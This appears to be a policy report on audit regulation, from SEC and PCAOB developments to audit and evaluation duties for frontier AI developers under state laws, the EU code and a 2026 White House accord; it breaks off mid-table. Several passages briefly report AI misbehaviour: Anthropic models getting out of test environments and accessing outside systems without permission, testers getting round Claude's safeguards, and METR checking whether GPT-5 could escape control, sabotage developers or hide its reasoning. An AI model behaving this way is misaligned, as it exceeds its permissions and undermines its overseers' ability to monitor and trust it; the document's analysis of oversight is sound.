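China had long refused to let the PCAOB inspect auditors there whose clients sold shares to Americans. In April 2020 Luckin Coffee, a Chinese chain listed on Nasdaq, disclosed that employees had invented about $300 million of sales. That December Congress passed the Holding Foreign Companies Accountable Act, which required the SEC to ban trading in a company's shares if the PCAOB could not inspect its auditor for three years in a row. Congress later cut the period to two years.

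After years of failed negotiation, the threat led China to sign an agreement in August 2022, and PCAOB inspectors examined audit files in Hong Kong that autumn. They reviewed eight audits by two firms, and in seven the auditors had not gathered enough evidence to support their opinions. This fits Lamoreaux's finding that auditors behave differently when inspectors cannot reach them. But the Luckin case was an awkward argument for the law, because Luckin's own auditor said it had found the false sales.

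### BF Borgers

Inspection did not prevent one of the largest failures of the period. In May 2024 the SEC accused BF Borgers, a Colorado audit firm with hundreds of small public clients, of ignoring auditing standards on a huge scale. The firm's work was used in more than 1,500 SEC filings between January 2021 and June 2023. The SEC found that the work did not meet PCAOB standards in at least three-quarters of the filings that relied on it.

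According to the SEC, the firm's staff copied working papers from earlier audits, changed the dates and presented them as new. The papers recorded planning meetings that had never happened. The firm agreed to pay $12 million and its owner, Benjamin Borgers, $2 million, and the SEC permanently barred both from practising before it. Clients had to find new auditors immediately, and many had to pay for fresh audits of past years.

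The SEC said that nobody had properly checked the accounts of BF Borgers' clients, but it did not say the accounts were false. Companies had kept hiring the firm even though PCAOB inspectors had criticised its audits in public reports. A cheap opinion from BF Borgers satisfied the law as well as an expensive one from a careful firm, so the audit requirement brought it customers even though it barely did any auditing.

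### Who no longer needs a controls attestation

Section 404(b) never took effect for the smallest companies. The SEC kept postponing it for those with a public float (the market value of shares held by outsiders) of less than $75 million. Congress permanently exempted these companies in 2010, and two further exemptions followed.

| Year | Decided by | Companies excused from section 404(b) |
|---|---|---|
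| 2010 | Congress | Those with a public float below $75 million |
| 2012 | Congress | Newly public companies with revenue below $1 billion (now $1.235 billion), for up to five years |
| 2020 | SEC | Those with revenue below $100 million and a public float below $700 million |
| 2026 (proposed) | SEC | Those with a public float below $2 billion, and all companies in their first five years |

The exemption covers only the auditor's attestation to management's annual report on controls. Exempt companies must still produce that report and have their accounts audited.

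### What the attestation costs

Peter Iliev (2010), in *The Effect of SOX Section 404*, used the $75 million float threshold to measure the cost of complying with section 404. Companies just above it had to comply in 2004, while otherwise similar companies just below it could wait. Because some companies had kept their float down to stay below the threshold, he sorted companies by their float in 2002, before the SEC had set the threshold. Compliance roughly doubled audit fees and reduced the market value of small companies, although it also led them to report profits more cautiously. His figures come from the first and most expensive year, and for American companies they combine the costs of the managers' report and the auditor's attestation.

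Later estimates are lower. The SEC's *Enhancement of Emerging Growth Company Accommodations and Simplification of Filer Status* (2026) cites a GAO study of 98 companies that lost their exemption. Their audit fees rose by a median of about $219,000 in the year they lost it, and the GAO attributed part of the rise to section 404(b).

For a company with $20 million of revenue, $219,000 is about 1.1 per cent of sales. A company with $2 billion of revenue could pay five times as much and spend only about 0.05 per cent. This difference is the best argument for exempting small companies, and it weakens as the exemption extends to larger ones. An earlier study that the SEC cites looked at how share prices reacted when the SEC postponed the requirement. Companies below $75 million gained 1.3 per cent if they received a longer delay than similar companies. For companies above $75 million, whose median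 value was $509 million, a longer delay made no significant difference.

### What investors lose without it

In *Benefits and Costs of Sarbanes-Oxley Section 404(b) Exemption*, Weili Ge, Allison Koester and Sarah McVay (2017) estimated the exemption's costs as well as its savings. Using the traits of companies with known control weaknesses, they estimated that roughly one in ten exempt companies had weaknesses that their managers did not report. They also estimated that the exemption saved small companies $388 million in audit fees between 2007 and 2014, but that companies that failed to find and fix weak controls earned $719 million less, and that investors were slow to mark down these companies' shares by a total of $935 million.

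Those figures are not directly comparable, so they do not establish that the exemption costs more than it saves. The $935 million is mostly a transfer, because an investor who sells an overpriced share gains what the buyer loses. The $719 million is a real loss if weak controls caused it, but badly run companies tend to have both weak controls and poor profits. Even so, the study identifies a cost of the exemption that audit fees alone leave out.

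Exempt companies also leave weaknesses unrepaired for longer. By the SEC's count, about 25 per cent of companies in the smallest class reported ineffective controls in each of the four years to 2024, compared with about 4 per cent in the middle class and 0.4 per cent in the largest. Size explains some of this gap, since a company with three bookkeepers cannot easily have one person check another's work.

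The most favourable evidence for exemptions is a 2024 working paper by Jennifer McCallen, Roy Schmardebeck and colleagues. They compared companies that the SEC exempted in 2020 with companies it did not, and found no significant difference in the quality of their accounts or in how often managers disclosed weaknesses. But the exempted companies had less than $100 million of revenue, and many had simple books. A drug developer with no product on the market, for example, cannot easily record sales too early. The result is a poor guide to the effect of exempting a manufacturer with a $1.5 billion float.

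Less than 6 per cent of exempt companies bought an attestation voluntarily in 2024. By contrast, about four in five public companies were buying audits of their accounts before the 1934 act required them. Managers apparently see much less value in adding an outside check of their controls than in having their accounts audited. The SEC takes the low figure to mean that most exempt companies think the attestation costs more than it is worth to them, but accepts that they may overlook public-good benefits, such as greater investor confidence.

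### The 2026 proposal

In May 2026 the SEC proposed the largest exemption so far. A company would need an attestation only after five years of reporting to the SEC and two consecutive years with a public float of at least $2 billion. This would exempt 1,596 companies, about 60 per cent of those now covered, and leave about 1,150 still covered. Some banks would still need attestations under separate banking rules that began in 1991.

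The SEC says the companies with scaled-down duties would make up only about 6.5 per cent of the market's total float. It estimates that the whole proposal, which would also cut disclosure about risks and executive pay, would save companies about $1.9 billion a year. At the GAO's median figure, the attestations would account for about $350 million of that, though these companies are larger than those the GAO studied and probably pay more.

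The SEC hopes that lower costs will persuade more companies to go public and stay public. The number of companies filing annual reports on its domestic forms fell from 6,996 in 2004 to 5,976 in 2024. But other research that the SEC cites attributes this decline mainly to mergers and the growth of private investment funds, which changes to the regulation of public companies would not reverse.

The law professor George Georgiev (2026) supports simpler categories but told the SEC not to adopt the proposal in its current form. He argued that Congress designed the 2012 exemption as a temporary on-ramp for new companies, whereas the SEC would make exemption the default for about 81 per cent of the domestic companies it analysed, for as long as they stayed below the new threshold. He also questioned the SEC's authority to exempt more companies by changing its definition of an "accelerated" filer,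 as it proposes. The 2010 law exempts companies that fall outside that definition.

The wording lets the SEC change the threshold. But Congress wrote the exemption for companies worth less than $75 million, and it is doubtful that it meant to let the SEC exempt most of the companies that remained covered. The plan was still a proposal at the end of October 2026.

### Attestation for carbon emissions

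In March 2024 the SEC tried to extend attestation beyond financial reporting. Its climate rule would have made larger companies disclose greenhouse gas emissions from their own operations and from the energy they bought, if material. An independent expert would then have attested to the figures.

The SEC planned to phase in emissions disclosure and assurance. The largest companies would have started disclosing for financial years beginning in 2026, with "limited assurance" required from 2029 and "reasonable assurance", the level of a financial audit, from 2033. Middle-sized companies would have started disclosing in 2028 and needed limited assurance from 2031, but not reasonable assurance. Smaller and newly public companies were exempt.

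Suppose a company reports that its factories emitted 100,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide. For limited assurance, the expert mainly asks how staff calculated the total and looks for unusual changes from the year before, then states that nothing suggested the figure was wrong. For reasonable assurance, the expert also tests fuel bills and meter readings, then states that the figure was fairly presented.

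The expert did not have to be an accountant, because engineering firms already did much of this work. The SEC protected experts who gave limited assurance from liability under section 11 of the 1933 Act because it feared that few would otherwise accept the work. Financial auditors received no such protection when Congress first required their certificates for new securities.

Companies, business groups and states sued, and the SEC suspended the rule in April 2024, before any company had to comply. It stopped defending the rule in court in March 2025, after the change of administration. The appeals court then put the case on hold and told the SEC to defend the rule or reconsider it. The rule was still suspended in May 2026, so it provides no evidence on whether such attestations would have worked. The SEC thought companies needed three years of published emissions figures before anyone attested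 to them, and seven before a full examination.

### Reports twice a year

The SEC also proposed in May 2026 to let companies report every six months instead of every three. President Trump had called for the change, arguing that it would help managers focus on the long term. SEC Chairman Paul Atkins said companies should decide how often to report (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, *SEC Proposes to Implement Optional Semiannual Reporting*, 2026).

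Auditors review quarterly accounts rather than audit them. A review is a much lighter check, done mostly by questioning managers and comparing figures. The law firm Bracewell (2026) explained that half-year accounts would need a review too. A company that switched to half-yearly reporting would have one review a year instead of three, and its annual audit would not change. Investors would lose more in disclosure than in checking, but an auditor would also have fewer chances to notice a problem like WorldCom's early.

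The proposal drew more than 63,000 individual letters by July, one of the largest responses in the SEC's history. According to Goodwin's *Semiannual Reporting* (2026), the overwhelming majority opposed it.

### The PCAOB after 2025

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have abolished the PCAOB and given its duties to the SEC. Supporters said the PCAOB duplicated the SEC's work and paid its board members too much. Opponents warned that the SEC would lose experienced inspectors and might have to renegotiate agreements with foreign governments, including the one with China. The Senate's parliamentarian ruled in June that the provision did not belong in a budget bill, and the Senate dropped it.

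The SEC could change the PCAOB without a new law because it appoints the board and approves its budget. In July 2025 the board's chair, Erica Williams, left at Atkins's request. Demetrios Logothetis, a former Ernst & Young partner, took over in 2026. George Botic stayed on the board, and Mark Calabria and Steven Laughton joined it. Kyle Hauptman filled the fifth seat in August (Hagy, 2026, *PCAOB swears in new board member*).

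The new board has scaled back some of its predecessor's plans. The PCAOB now proposes to withdraw a 2024 requirement that the largest audit firms have an outsider evaluate their quality controls, according to Law360's *PCAOB Eyes Rollbacks Of Biden-Era Quality Control Rules*. *PCAOB reorganizes investor advocate and other offices* (Cohn, 2026) reported that in August 2026 the PCAOB was preparing to close its Office of the Investor Advocate.

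In November the board approved a five-year plan and a 2027 budget of $350 million, about 12 per cent less than in 2025. The budget still needed the SEC's approval. *PCAOB approves five-year strategy and $350m budget for 2027* (Umesh, 2026) describes plans to modernise auditing standards and to overhaul inspections so that they find poor audits sooner. Enforcement will concentrate on misconduct that causes demonstrable financial harm.

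Faster inspections could have helped with BF Borgers, which kept its clients for years after inspectors first criticised it. The narrower approach to enforcement is more worrying, because it can leave a bad audit unpunished until a company fails. The SEC was able to act against BF Borgers without proving that any investor had lost money.

The plan also includes a promise to make inspection findings more transparent to investors and audit committees, but the 2002 act still limits the publication of criticism of firms' quality controls.

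## Audit duties in frontier AI laws and pledges, 2024 to 2026

While the SEC was excusing more companies from having an auditor check their controls, lawmakers began to consider such checks for frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models. Most of the large developers publish a safety framework, which describes how they test their models for severe risks and what they will do if the results are bad. Anthropic published one in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed within a year, although no law required it.

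Suppose a developer's framework promises to test every new model on whether it can help a novice make a biological weapon, and to add stronger safeguards before releasing any model that scores above 60 per cent. The developer then announces that its latest model scored 40 per cent, a result that so far is only self-reported, and releases it.

The laws and pledges from these years often mention auditors and evaluators together, although they do different jobs. An auditor would check the company's records to see whether staff ran the test, got 40 per cent and followed the framework. An evaluator would test the model directly, and might get 70 per cent by asking better questions. A company with a dangerous model can therefore pass an honest audit if its own test was too weak to reveal the danger.

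### The audit clause in SB 1047

California's legislature passed the first major bill with an audit duty, SB 1047, in August 2024. It covered models that cost more than $100 million to train and used more than 10²⁶ computing operations. From 2026, their developers would have had to hire an outside auditor every year to check whether they had complied with the bill's safety duties. The auditor would also have assessed the developer's internal controls and signed a report, and the developer would have published a redacted copy. A state agency would have written binding rules for these audits.

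Those safety duties went well beyond disclosure. A developer had to be able to shut its model down completely, and had to take reasonable care that the model did not cause mass casualties or comparable harm. Checking for a shutdown procedure is fairly simple, but deciding whether a company had taken reasonable care would have been much harder, because there was no agreed standard for developing such a model carefully.

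Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. He objected that it focused only on the largest and most expensive models, which could give the public a "false sense of security" about smaller ones. His veto message did not specifically criticize the audit clause. Newsom also asked a group of academics for advice. Their final report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), suggested outside evaluations as one way to make developers more transparent.

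### Published frameworks in California and New York

State senator Scott Wiener, the sponsor of SB 1047, tried again in 2025 with SB 53. One version would have required annual audits from 2030, but legislators removed that clause in September, shortly before passing the bill. Newsom signed it that month.

SB 53 requires frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish a safety framework and follow it. When they release a new model, they must also publish a summary of their risk assessments and describe how far outside evaluators were involved. The law bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and California's attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. Congress could have passed a similar law for company accounts in 1933, requiring disclosure and penalizing false statements without requiring an independent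 audit.

A dispute in February 2026 showed how hard it is to enforce such a law from outside. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of releasing a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, without the safeguards its own framework required for models with high cybersecurity risk. OpenAI replied that the safeguards applied only if the model could also work independently for long periods, which it believed this one could not, and conceded that the framework's wording was ambiguous. An auditor with access to OpenAI's records could have checked the tests behind that belief, but would also have had to interpret ambiguous wording that OpenAI itself had written.

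The original bill for New York's RAISE Act would also have required large developers to hire an outside auditor each year, but the version Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025 dropped the requirement. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* reports that advocates had pushed for mandatory audits in both states and that neither final law kept the requirement.

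According to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois joins growing state level effort to regulate frontier AI*, both laws require a large developer to describe its approach to third-party assessment, but neither has an equivalent of an audit duty. A developer that rarely uses outside assessors could apparently comply by saying so, which would at least tell readers how little outside checking there had been.

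### What an Illinois auditor must check

Illinois restored the audit requirement in SB 315, which became law in July 2026. The law firm Cooley (2026) described the change as a move from self-reported compliance to outside verification and compared it with the audits that the European Union already requires of large online platforms. The duty begins on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a company first qualifies as a large frontier developer, whichever is later. The revenue threshold is $500 million, as in California.

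Lawyers describe the audit's scope differently. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) describes an audit of compliance with the act's obligations in general, while DLA Piper (2026) and Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* describe one limited to the section on safety frameworks. The narrower reading matches the state Senate-passed text of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which calls for an audit of compliance with "this Section".

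The duties to report serious incidents within 72 hours and to protect whistleblowers are in other sections, so on the narrower reading an auditor could give a developer a favorable report without checking whether it had concealed an incident.

The section on frameworks is still broad. A large developer must publish a framework, follow it, and review it at least once a year. The framework must cover ten topics, including the thresholds at which a model becomes dangerous, the security of unreleased models, and the risks of using models inside the company. The section also bans misleading statements about catastrophic risk. An auditor checking compliance with the whole section would have to compare the developer's public claims with its records, which is close to attesting to the disclosure itself.

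The developer writes most of the criteria for its own audit. The act requires the company to describe its approach to each topic but sets no minimum level of safety. In the earlier example, a developer that promised to add safeguards above 60 per cent would fail the audit if it released a model that scored 70 per cent without them. A rival whose framework set the limit at 90 per cent could release an equally dangerous model and pass. George O. May's 1933 proposal for company accounts also relied on each company's stated methods.

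This arrangement makes it harder for a company to drop a promise quietly when a release is late. It also gives the company a reason to promise less, because breaking a framework can lead to a fine, and a commitment to "appropriate testing" is much easier to satisfy than a numerical limit. Publication provides some protection, since anyone can compare companies' frameworks, but only people who understand the subject will see which promises are empty.

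### Who may do the Illinois audit

The auditor must have "demonstrated competence", including experience of employing or contracting people with technical expertise in the safety of frontier models. The act requires audits to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". It does not require auditors to hold a licence, and no state body registers or inspects them.

Accountants have general standards for attesting to subjects other than accounts, on matters such as planning the work and gathering enough evidence. But an auditor cannot use them to judge whether a particular test for biological risk was any good. Auditors of company accounts faced a similar gap until the profession approved its first general standards in 1948. SB 1047 would have had a state agency write the rules, but Illinois did not assign that job to anyone.

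To keep the audit independent, neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, so a firm that owned the developer's shares would be disqualified. The developer may pay the auditor, but the payment cannot depend on the result, which rules out a bonus for a clean report.

Under the Illinois rule, the developer still chooses and pays its auditor, and can hire a different one the next year. The Senate's text does not require directors to choose the auditor, and it does not expressly stop the auditor from also selling the developer advice on its framework. After Enron, Congress banned auditors from selling many such services to their audit clients. But the Illinois auditor must describe in its report any conflicts of interest its staff have and how it manages conflicts.

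The developer must give the auditor all materials reasonably necessary for the work, including unredacted versions of what it has published. The developer may require the auditor to read them on its premises and may restrict copying and note-taking. These limits are reasonable for material that could help someone steal a model or build a weapon, but an auditor who cannot keep notes or copies will have trouble proving later that the work was thorough. PCAOB inspectors can review an old audit only because accountants must keep their working papers.

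### What the public will see

The auditor's report must state whether the developer has "substantially complied", describe any material departures and the reasons for them, and assess the developer's internal controls. It must also explain the auditor's methods and the kind of information the auditor reviewed. A lead auditor signs it. The report is more informative than the standard opinion on a company's accounts.

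The developer then has 30 days to publish a summary and a copy of the report, and to send the copy to the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency. It may first remove trade secrets and anything that would endanger cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but it must describe the nature of what it removed. The developer decides on these redactions, and the same exceptions apply when officials ask for access to the report. Readers have no easy way to tell whether a removed passage contained a trade secret or just an embarrassing finding.

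A developer that fails to have the audit done faces a penalty of up to $1 million, and up to $3 million for a later violation. For a company just above the revenue threshold, $1 million is 0.2 per cent of a year's sales. Only the attorney general can sue under the act, and its penalties fall on developers, so auditors face nothing like the liability that section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933 placed on accountants. The vetoed California bill would have prohibited auditors from knowingly misrepresenting anything material in the report.

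The first audits under the Illinois law will not begin before 2028, so none can be judged yet. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls the audit requirement the most significant difference between the Illinois law and those of California and New York. MultiState notes that the delay gives would-be auditors roughly a year and a half from the law's passage to hire experts and develop their methods.

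### External evaluators in the European code

The European Union put more weight on testing models than on auditing companies. Its AI Act places extra duties on providers of the most capable general-purpose models, and a voluntary code of practice published in July 2025 gives them one way to show that they comply. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta declined.

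A signatory must normally have qualified, independent outside evaluators test a model for each systemic risk, in addition to its own tests. The code makes an exception if the model is similar to, or no riskier than, one already shown to be safe. It makes another if the company looked early for qualified evaluators, for example through a public call lasting 20 business days, and found none. In that case, the company must account for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable.

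That second exception was a practical response to a shortage of evaluators, but it weakens the requirement where an outside check may be most useful. New kinds of risk are likely to have few independent experts, so the company can end up relying on its own tests for the risks people understand least.

Companies send their detailed reports on each model to the European Commission's AI Office, along with any available reports from outside evaluators. They publish only summaries, and only where necessary. The main reader is therefore a regulator that can ask follow-up questions, as a banker could with a borrower in the 1920s. The public will probably learn less from this process than from an Illinois audit, but the outside evaluators will have tried to make the model do something dangerous, which Illinois does not require of auditors.

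### Reviews that outsiders have already done

Several outsiders had tested models or reviewed developers' claims before any law required it. In November 2024 the American and British governments' AI safety institutes published the results of tests on an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic had let them examine before its release. The published results included a finding unfavourable to Anthropic, that the American testers got round the model's built-in safeguards in most cases.

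METR, a non-profit group that measures what AI models can do, published a fuller account of its work on OpenAI's GPT-5 in August 2025. It considered whether the model could cause a catastrophe by greatly speeding up AI research, by surviving on its own outside human control, or by sabotaging its developers. METR had access to the model before release and could read its reasoning, the working notes it writes before it answers. METR estimated that GPT-5 could complete half of software tasks that each take a skilled person about 2 hours and 17 minutes. It concluded that the model was far from having the abilities that would make any of these dangers likely.

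Reading a model's reasoning is useful only if the reasoning is honest. METR therefore gave OpenAI a checklist of questions, including some about whether training could have taught the model to hide its thinking. OpenAI's answers supported METR's conclusion, but METR could not check most of them against company records, as an auditor could have.

METR disclosed that OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve its GPT-5 report before publication, because OpenAI had shared confidential information. METR does not charge developers for such evaluations, so it had no fee to lose. But it depended on OpenAI for access, and OpenAI could refuse to cooperate on the next report if it disliked this one. The report is good evidence of what GPT-5 could do, but much weaker evidence that a voluntary reviewer could publish a damaging conclusion.

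A later review came closer to an attestation, because an outside party gave a public conclusion on a company's statement about itself. In October 2025 Anthropic published a report arguing that the risk of its Claude Opus 4 model carrying out sabotage that led to a catastrophe was very low, though not negligible. METR reviewed the report and published its own opinion, which agreed with Anthropic about the overall level of risk but disputed parts of the argument. However, METR had no agreed criteria for what such a statement must contain, so another reviewer could have reached a different conclusion without either making a mistake. Researchers have since proposed graded levels of assurance, so that readers would know how deeply a reviewer had looked.

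### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of six companies signed the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", a two-page document in which the companies all promised outside checks. The White House also calls it the Accord on Super Intelligence, using the administration's new name for AI. Sundar Pichai signed for Google, Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Elon Musk for xAI and Jensen Huang for the chip maker Nvidia.

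webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) gives the terms almost clause by clause. Each company promises four layers of "controls and audits":

- internal controls that monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training and after release;
- an internal team that makes sure these controls work and that someone fixes any problems;
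- an independent external auditor or evaluator that assesses whether the controls, monitoring and detection are "operating as intended";
- an independent committee of the board that receives reports from all of them.

Public companies have had much the same structure since the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. Like the act's section 404(b) attestation, the accord's external check covers a company's controls and not its published statements. A developer with excellent controls could satisfy the accord while exaggerating on its website how safe its models were.

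The controls must cover cyberattacks, biological and chemical threats, and models that break into other systems. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) connects the last item with recent disclosures. Anthropic had reported four cases in which its models got out of test environments and accessed other organisations' systems without permission, and OpenAI and Meta had reported incidents of their own. These reports count in favour of self-reporting, since the companies published bad news about themselves, but they can't show how many incidents the companies missed or chose not to publish.

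Compared with the Illinois law, the accord applies sooner but demands much less.

| | Illinois SB 315 | White House accord |
|---|---|---|
| Companies covered | Frontier developers with revenue above $500 million | Six signatories |
| What the outsider assesses | Compliance with the section on frameworks, and internal controls | Whether controls, monitoring and detection work as intended |
| Rule on independence | No financial interest on either side, and no fee that depends on the result | "Independent", without a detailed test |
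| Who receives the report | The public and state officials, with redactions | The board committee |
| Penalty for having no outside check | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million | None |

Trump described the accord as morally binding and told reporters that AI companies should police themselves. Basu (2026) summed up the terms in similar words in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, Londono (2026) of the Cato Institute, a libertarian research group, welcomed the accord as a step towards a standard for self-regulation but warned that it left other questions about governing frontier AI unanswered.

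### The December deadlines and Jay Clayton's task force

The accord included no dates, and a White House task force, the Super Intelligence Force, had the job of turning it into a timetable. *Trump unveils AI task force* (Ruberry, 2026) reported on 4 October that the director of national intelligence and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission would lead the task force. It had adopted a charter by mid-October, according to *White House’s AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026).

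The director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, chaired the SEC from 2017 to 2020. He knows the system of company audits well, including the arguments for limiting it, and the SEC adopted its 2020 exemption from section 404(b) under his leadership. As chair of the task force, he lacks the kind of powers over AI developers that the SEC has over public companies. He cannot reject a developer's choice of auditor or fine a developer that fails to hire one.

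On 3 December the task force and the six companies agreed on deadlines, with SpaceX listed in place of xAI. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a plan for its technical controls. By 31 January 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and "will aim" to have held a meeting of its independent board committee. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes the news site Semafor's description of the accord as nonbinding, and it remained so after the deadlines were set.

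The deadlines are in an awkward order, because a company can hire its auditor a month before it must have standards for the auditor to apply. That could help if the auditor points out gaps while the company is still drafting, but an auditor who helps write the standards will later be checking some of its own work. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, also points out that the auditors have no date by which they must finish. A company could hire a firm on 31 December, meet the deadline, and not receive a report for years.

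The White House also described the auditor's job differently in December. Under the accord, the auditor is to assess whether the company's controls work. In the statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, the companies hire an auditor "to monitor model safety". The accord's first layer makes monitoring the company's own responsibility. If the auditor takes over some of it, nobody outside the company will be checking that part. The wording may just be loose, but the engagement contracts will have to define the auditor's job, and neither document requires the companies to publish them.

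The White House statement did not name any auditors. The choice of auditors will reveal a good deal about how the companies understand the accord. An accounting firm would know how to test controls and document the results, but would need to hire people who understand the models. A group like METR has that understanding but little experience examining a large company's records.

### Federal bills

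Members of Congress have proposed both private and government checks. The VET AI Act, which Senators John Hickenlooper and Shelley Moore Capito introduced in 2024, would have directed the federal standards agency to write voluntary guidelines for outside assessments of AI systems. The bill would have addressed the lack of auditing standards but would not have required anyone to hire an auditor. That Congress ended without passing it.

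In September 2025 Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed a much stronger measure, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act. It would require developers to submit advanced AI systems to a Department of Energy testing programme before deploying them, with penalties of at least $1 million a day for violations. The programme resembles the corps of federal auditors that senators briefly discussed in 1933. Developers could no longer choose their own examiner, but the department would have to compete with them for scarce specialists.

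The signatories of the White House accord agreed that it "may make sense to codify" their promises in law eventually. Such a law could affect the audits in Illinois, because the Senate's text lets a developer comply with an equivalent federal standard instead of the state's rules. Illinois officials could accept a federal standard only if it required independent audits of both risk assessments and safety incident reporting that were at least as strict as the state's. A voluntary accord would be unlikely to qualify, and even a statute that copied its four layers word for word might fall short, because the accord does not mention audits of incident reports.

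## Whether frontier AI meets the conditions that made audits work

When Congress required audits in 1933, most public companies already paid for them, and the people who read the auditors' certificates had their own money at stake. Written auditing standards and federal inspections of auditors came much later.

Frontier AI lacks most of those later safeguards, as might be expected of a young field. It also lacks some conditions that securities law had from the start, and those gaps are more serious.

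| Condition | Securities law in 1933 | What came later | Frontier AI in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A profession | About 15,000 certified public accountants, of uneven quality | Registration of audit firms after 2002 | A few hundred specialists, with accounting and security firms moving in |
| Agreed criteria | Voluntary bulletins and competing accounting methods | Accounting bulletins from 1939, auditing standards from 1948 | Mostly each developer's own framework |
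| Users who want the check | Investors and lenders, who bore the losses | The government, as insurer of bank deposits | Business customers and insurers, but outsiders could suffer much of the harm |
| Liability for a careless opinion | Section 11, for new securities | Narrower rights to sue over ordinary trading | No equivalent |
| Access to records | By agreement with the client | A duty from 1941 to disclose omitted steps | By agreement, with a legal duty on developers in Illinois from 2028 |
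| Independence from the payer | A ban on shareholdings and jobs, but the client chose and paid | Limits on consulting, and directors who choose the auditor | The developer chooses the evaluator and either pays it or controls its access |
| Oversight of auditors | State licensing boards | Peer review from 1977, the PCAOB from 2002 | No inspector |

### Investors' losses and strangers' losses

Investors who rely on a false balance sheet lose their own money, so sound companies in the 1920s could get a better price for their shares by buying an audit. An AI developer's customers also care whether a model is safe for their own use. But some of the worst harms that safety frameworks cover, such as a biological attack, would fall mostly on people who had never dealt with the developer.

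Suppose a serious accident would cost a developer's customers $50 million and everyone else $950 million, and an audit cuts the yearly chance of one from 2 per cent to 1 per cent. The audit is then worth $500,000 a year to the customers and $9.5 million to everyone else. If the audit costs $1 million a year, the customers will not pay enough extra to cover it, even though it prevents $10 million a year in expected harm.

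A developer that had to compensate everyone else it harmed would have a reason to buy the audit anyway, and so would its insurer. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, the fullest proposal for such audits, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) hope that insurers will offer better terms to businesses that use audited models. They also report that some insurers have begun to exclude AI harms from their policies, and that some developers put little effort into selling to businesses. Those developers would face little pressure from business customers to be audited.

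In a 2026 Quinnipiac University poll, 86 per cent of Americans favoured mandatory independent safety standards for AI developers even if development slowed (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026, *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*). Voters can press for a law, but unlike bankers in the 1920s, they cannot refuse a loan until the borrower produces a certificate.

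This difference also limits what we can learn about mandates from the 1930s. The 1934 requirement added little, because most companies were already buying audits for their investors. AI developers are unlikely to buy audits as readily for the benefit of strangers.

### A small profession without agreed criteria

Brundage and colleagues estimate that, at the start of 2026, the specialist groups that test frontier models employed perhaps a few hundred people. METR had between 21 and 50 staff, and Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, had 15 to 20. That is far fewer than Carter's 15,000 accountants, but the gap is less alarming because only a handful of companies train frontier models.

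A bigger concern is that evaluators come from a narrow group. Kalkar and colleagues cite research that found close social ties between evaluators and the staff of the companies they evaluate. People who share friends and theories about AI risk may overlook the same things, even without financial ties. Accountants and security auditors would come from outside this group, but most know little about how models behave.

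Frontier AI needs an equivalent of accounting principles, to define how safe a model or company must be, and an equivalent of auditing standards, to define how an outsider should test that. The field has made more progress on the second. A group of evaluation organisations has published a first standard, AEF-1, which covers matters such as who did the evaluation, what access they had and whether the developer could restrict publication. But evaluators still disagree about what counts as a dangerous ability, and developers' safety claims are often too vague to verify.

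NTIA's *Financial Assurance* (2024) called the financial system "an obvious referent" for AI two years before the White House accord. The section, part of the Commerce Department agency's report on AI accountability, described how private bodies draft the rules under the SEC's supervision, with the Financial Accounting Standards Board responsible for accounting principles and the PCAOB for auditing standards.

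The agency also collected ideas from public comments, including a PCAOB-style board for AI auditors, a federal regulator to oversee AI standards, and an annual assessment by public companies of their controls over AI risk, attested to by an auditor. The last idea resembles section 404 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. NTIA judged the financial system relatively effective, and drew part of its account from the accounting firm PwC, which had urged policymakers to treat financial reporting as the "gold standard". PwC sells audits, and one of its predecessors, Price Waterhouse, audited McKesson & Robbins.

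The lack of criteria does not rule out useful audits. Congress required certified accounts while respected accountants still followed contradictory methods. But an auditor in 1933 could check some facts regardless of accounting method, for example by asking a bank whether an account held $20,000. The result of a test of whether a model could help someone build a weapon depends heavily on who designs the test and how hard they try.

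### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues define a frontier AI audit as outside verification of a developer's safety and security claims, and evaluation of its systems and practices against relevant standards. The auditors must have deep and secure access to non-public information. Such an audit combines an auditor's checking of records with an evaluator's testing of models.

The audit would cover deliberate misuse, unintended model behaviour, theft or tampering, and social harms such as emotional dependence on a chatbot. It would examine the whole company, including its computing hardware and how it makes decisions. An auditor who checked only the model on sale could miss a more dangerous one that staff were using internally. They could also miss a weakly guarded server from which a thief could copy the model and run it without safeguards.

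No single audit could establish all this, so they propose four AI Assurance Levels. The dates and costs below are their rough estimates from January 2026.

| Level | Main access | Time and cost | When feasible |
|---|---|---|---|
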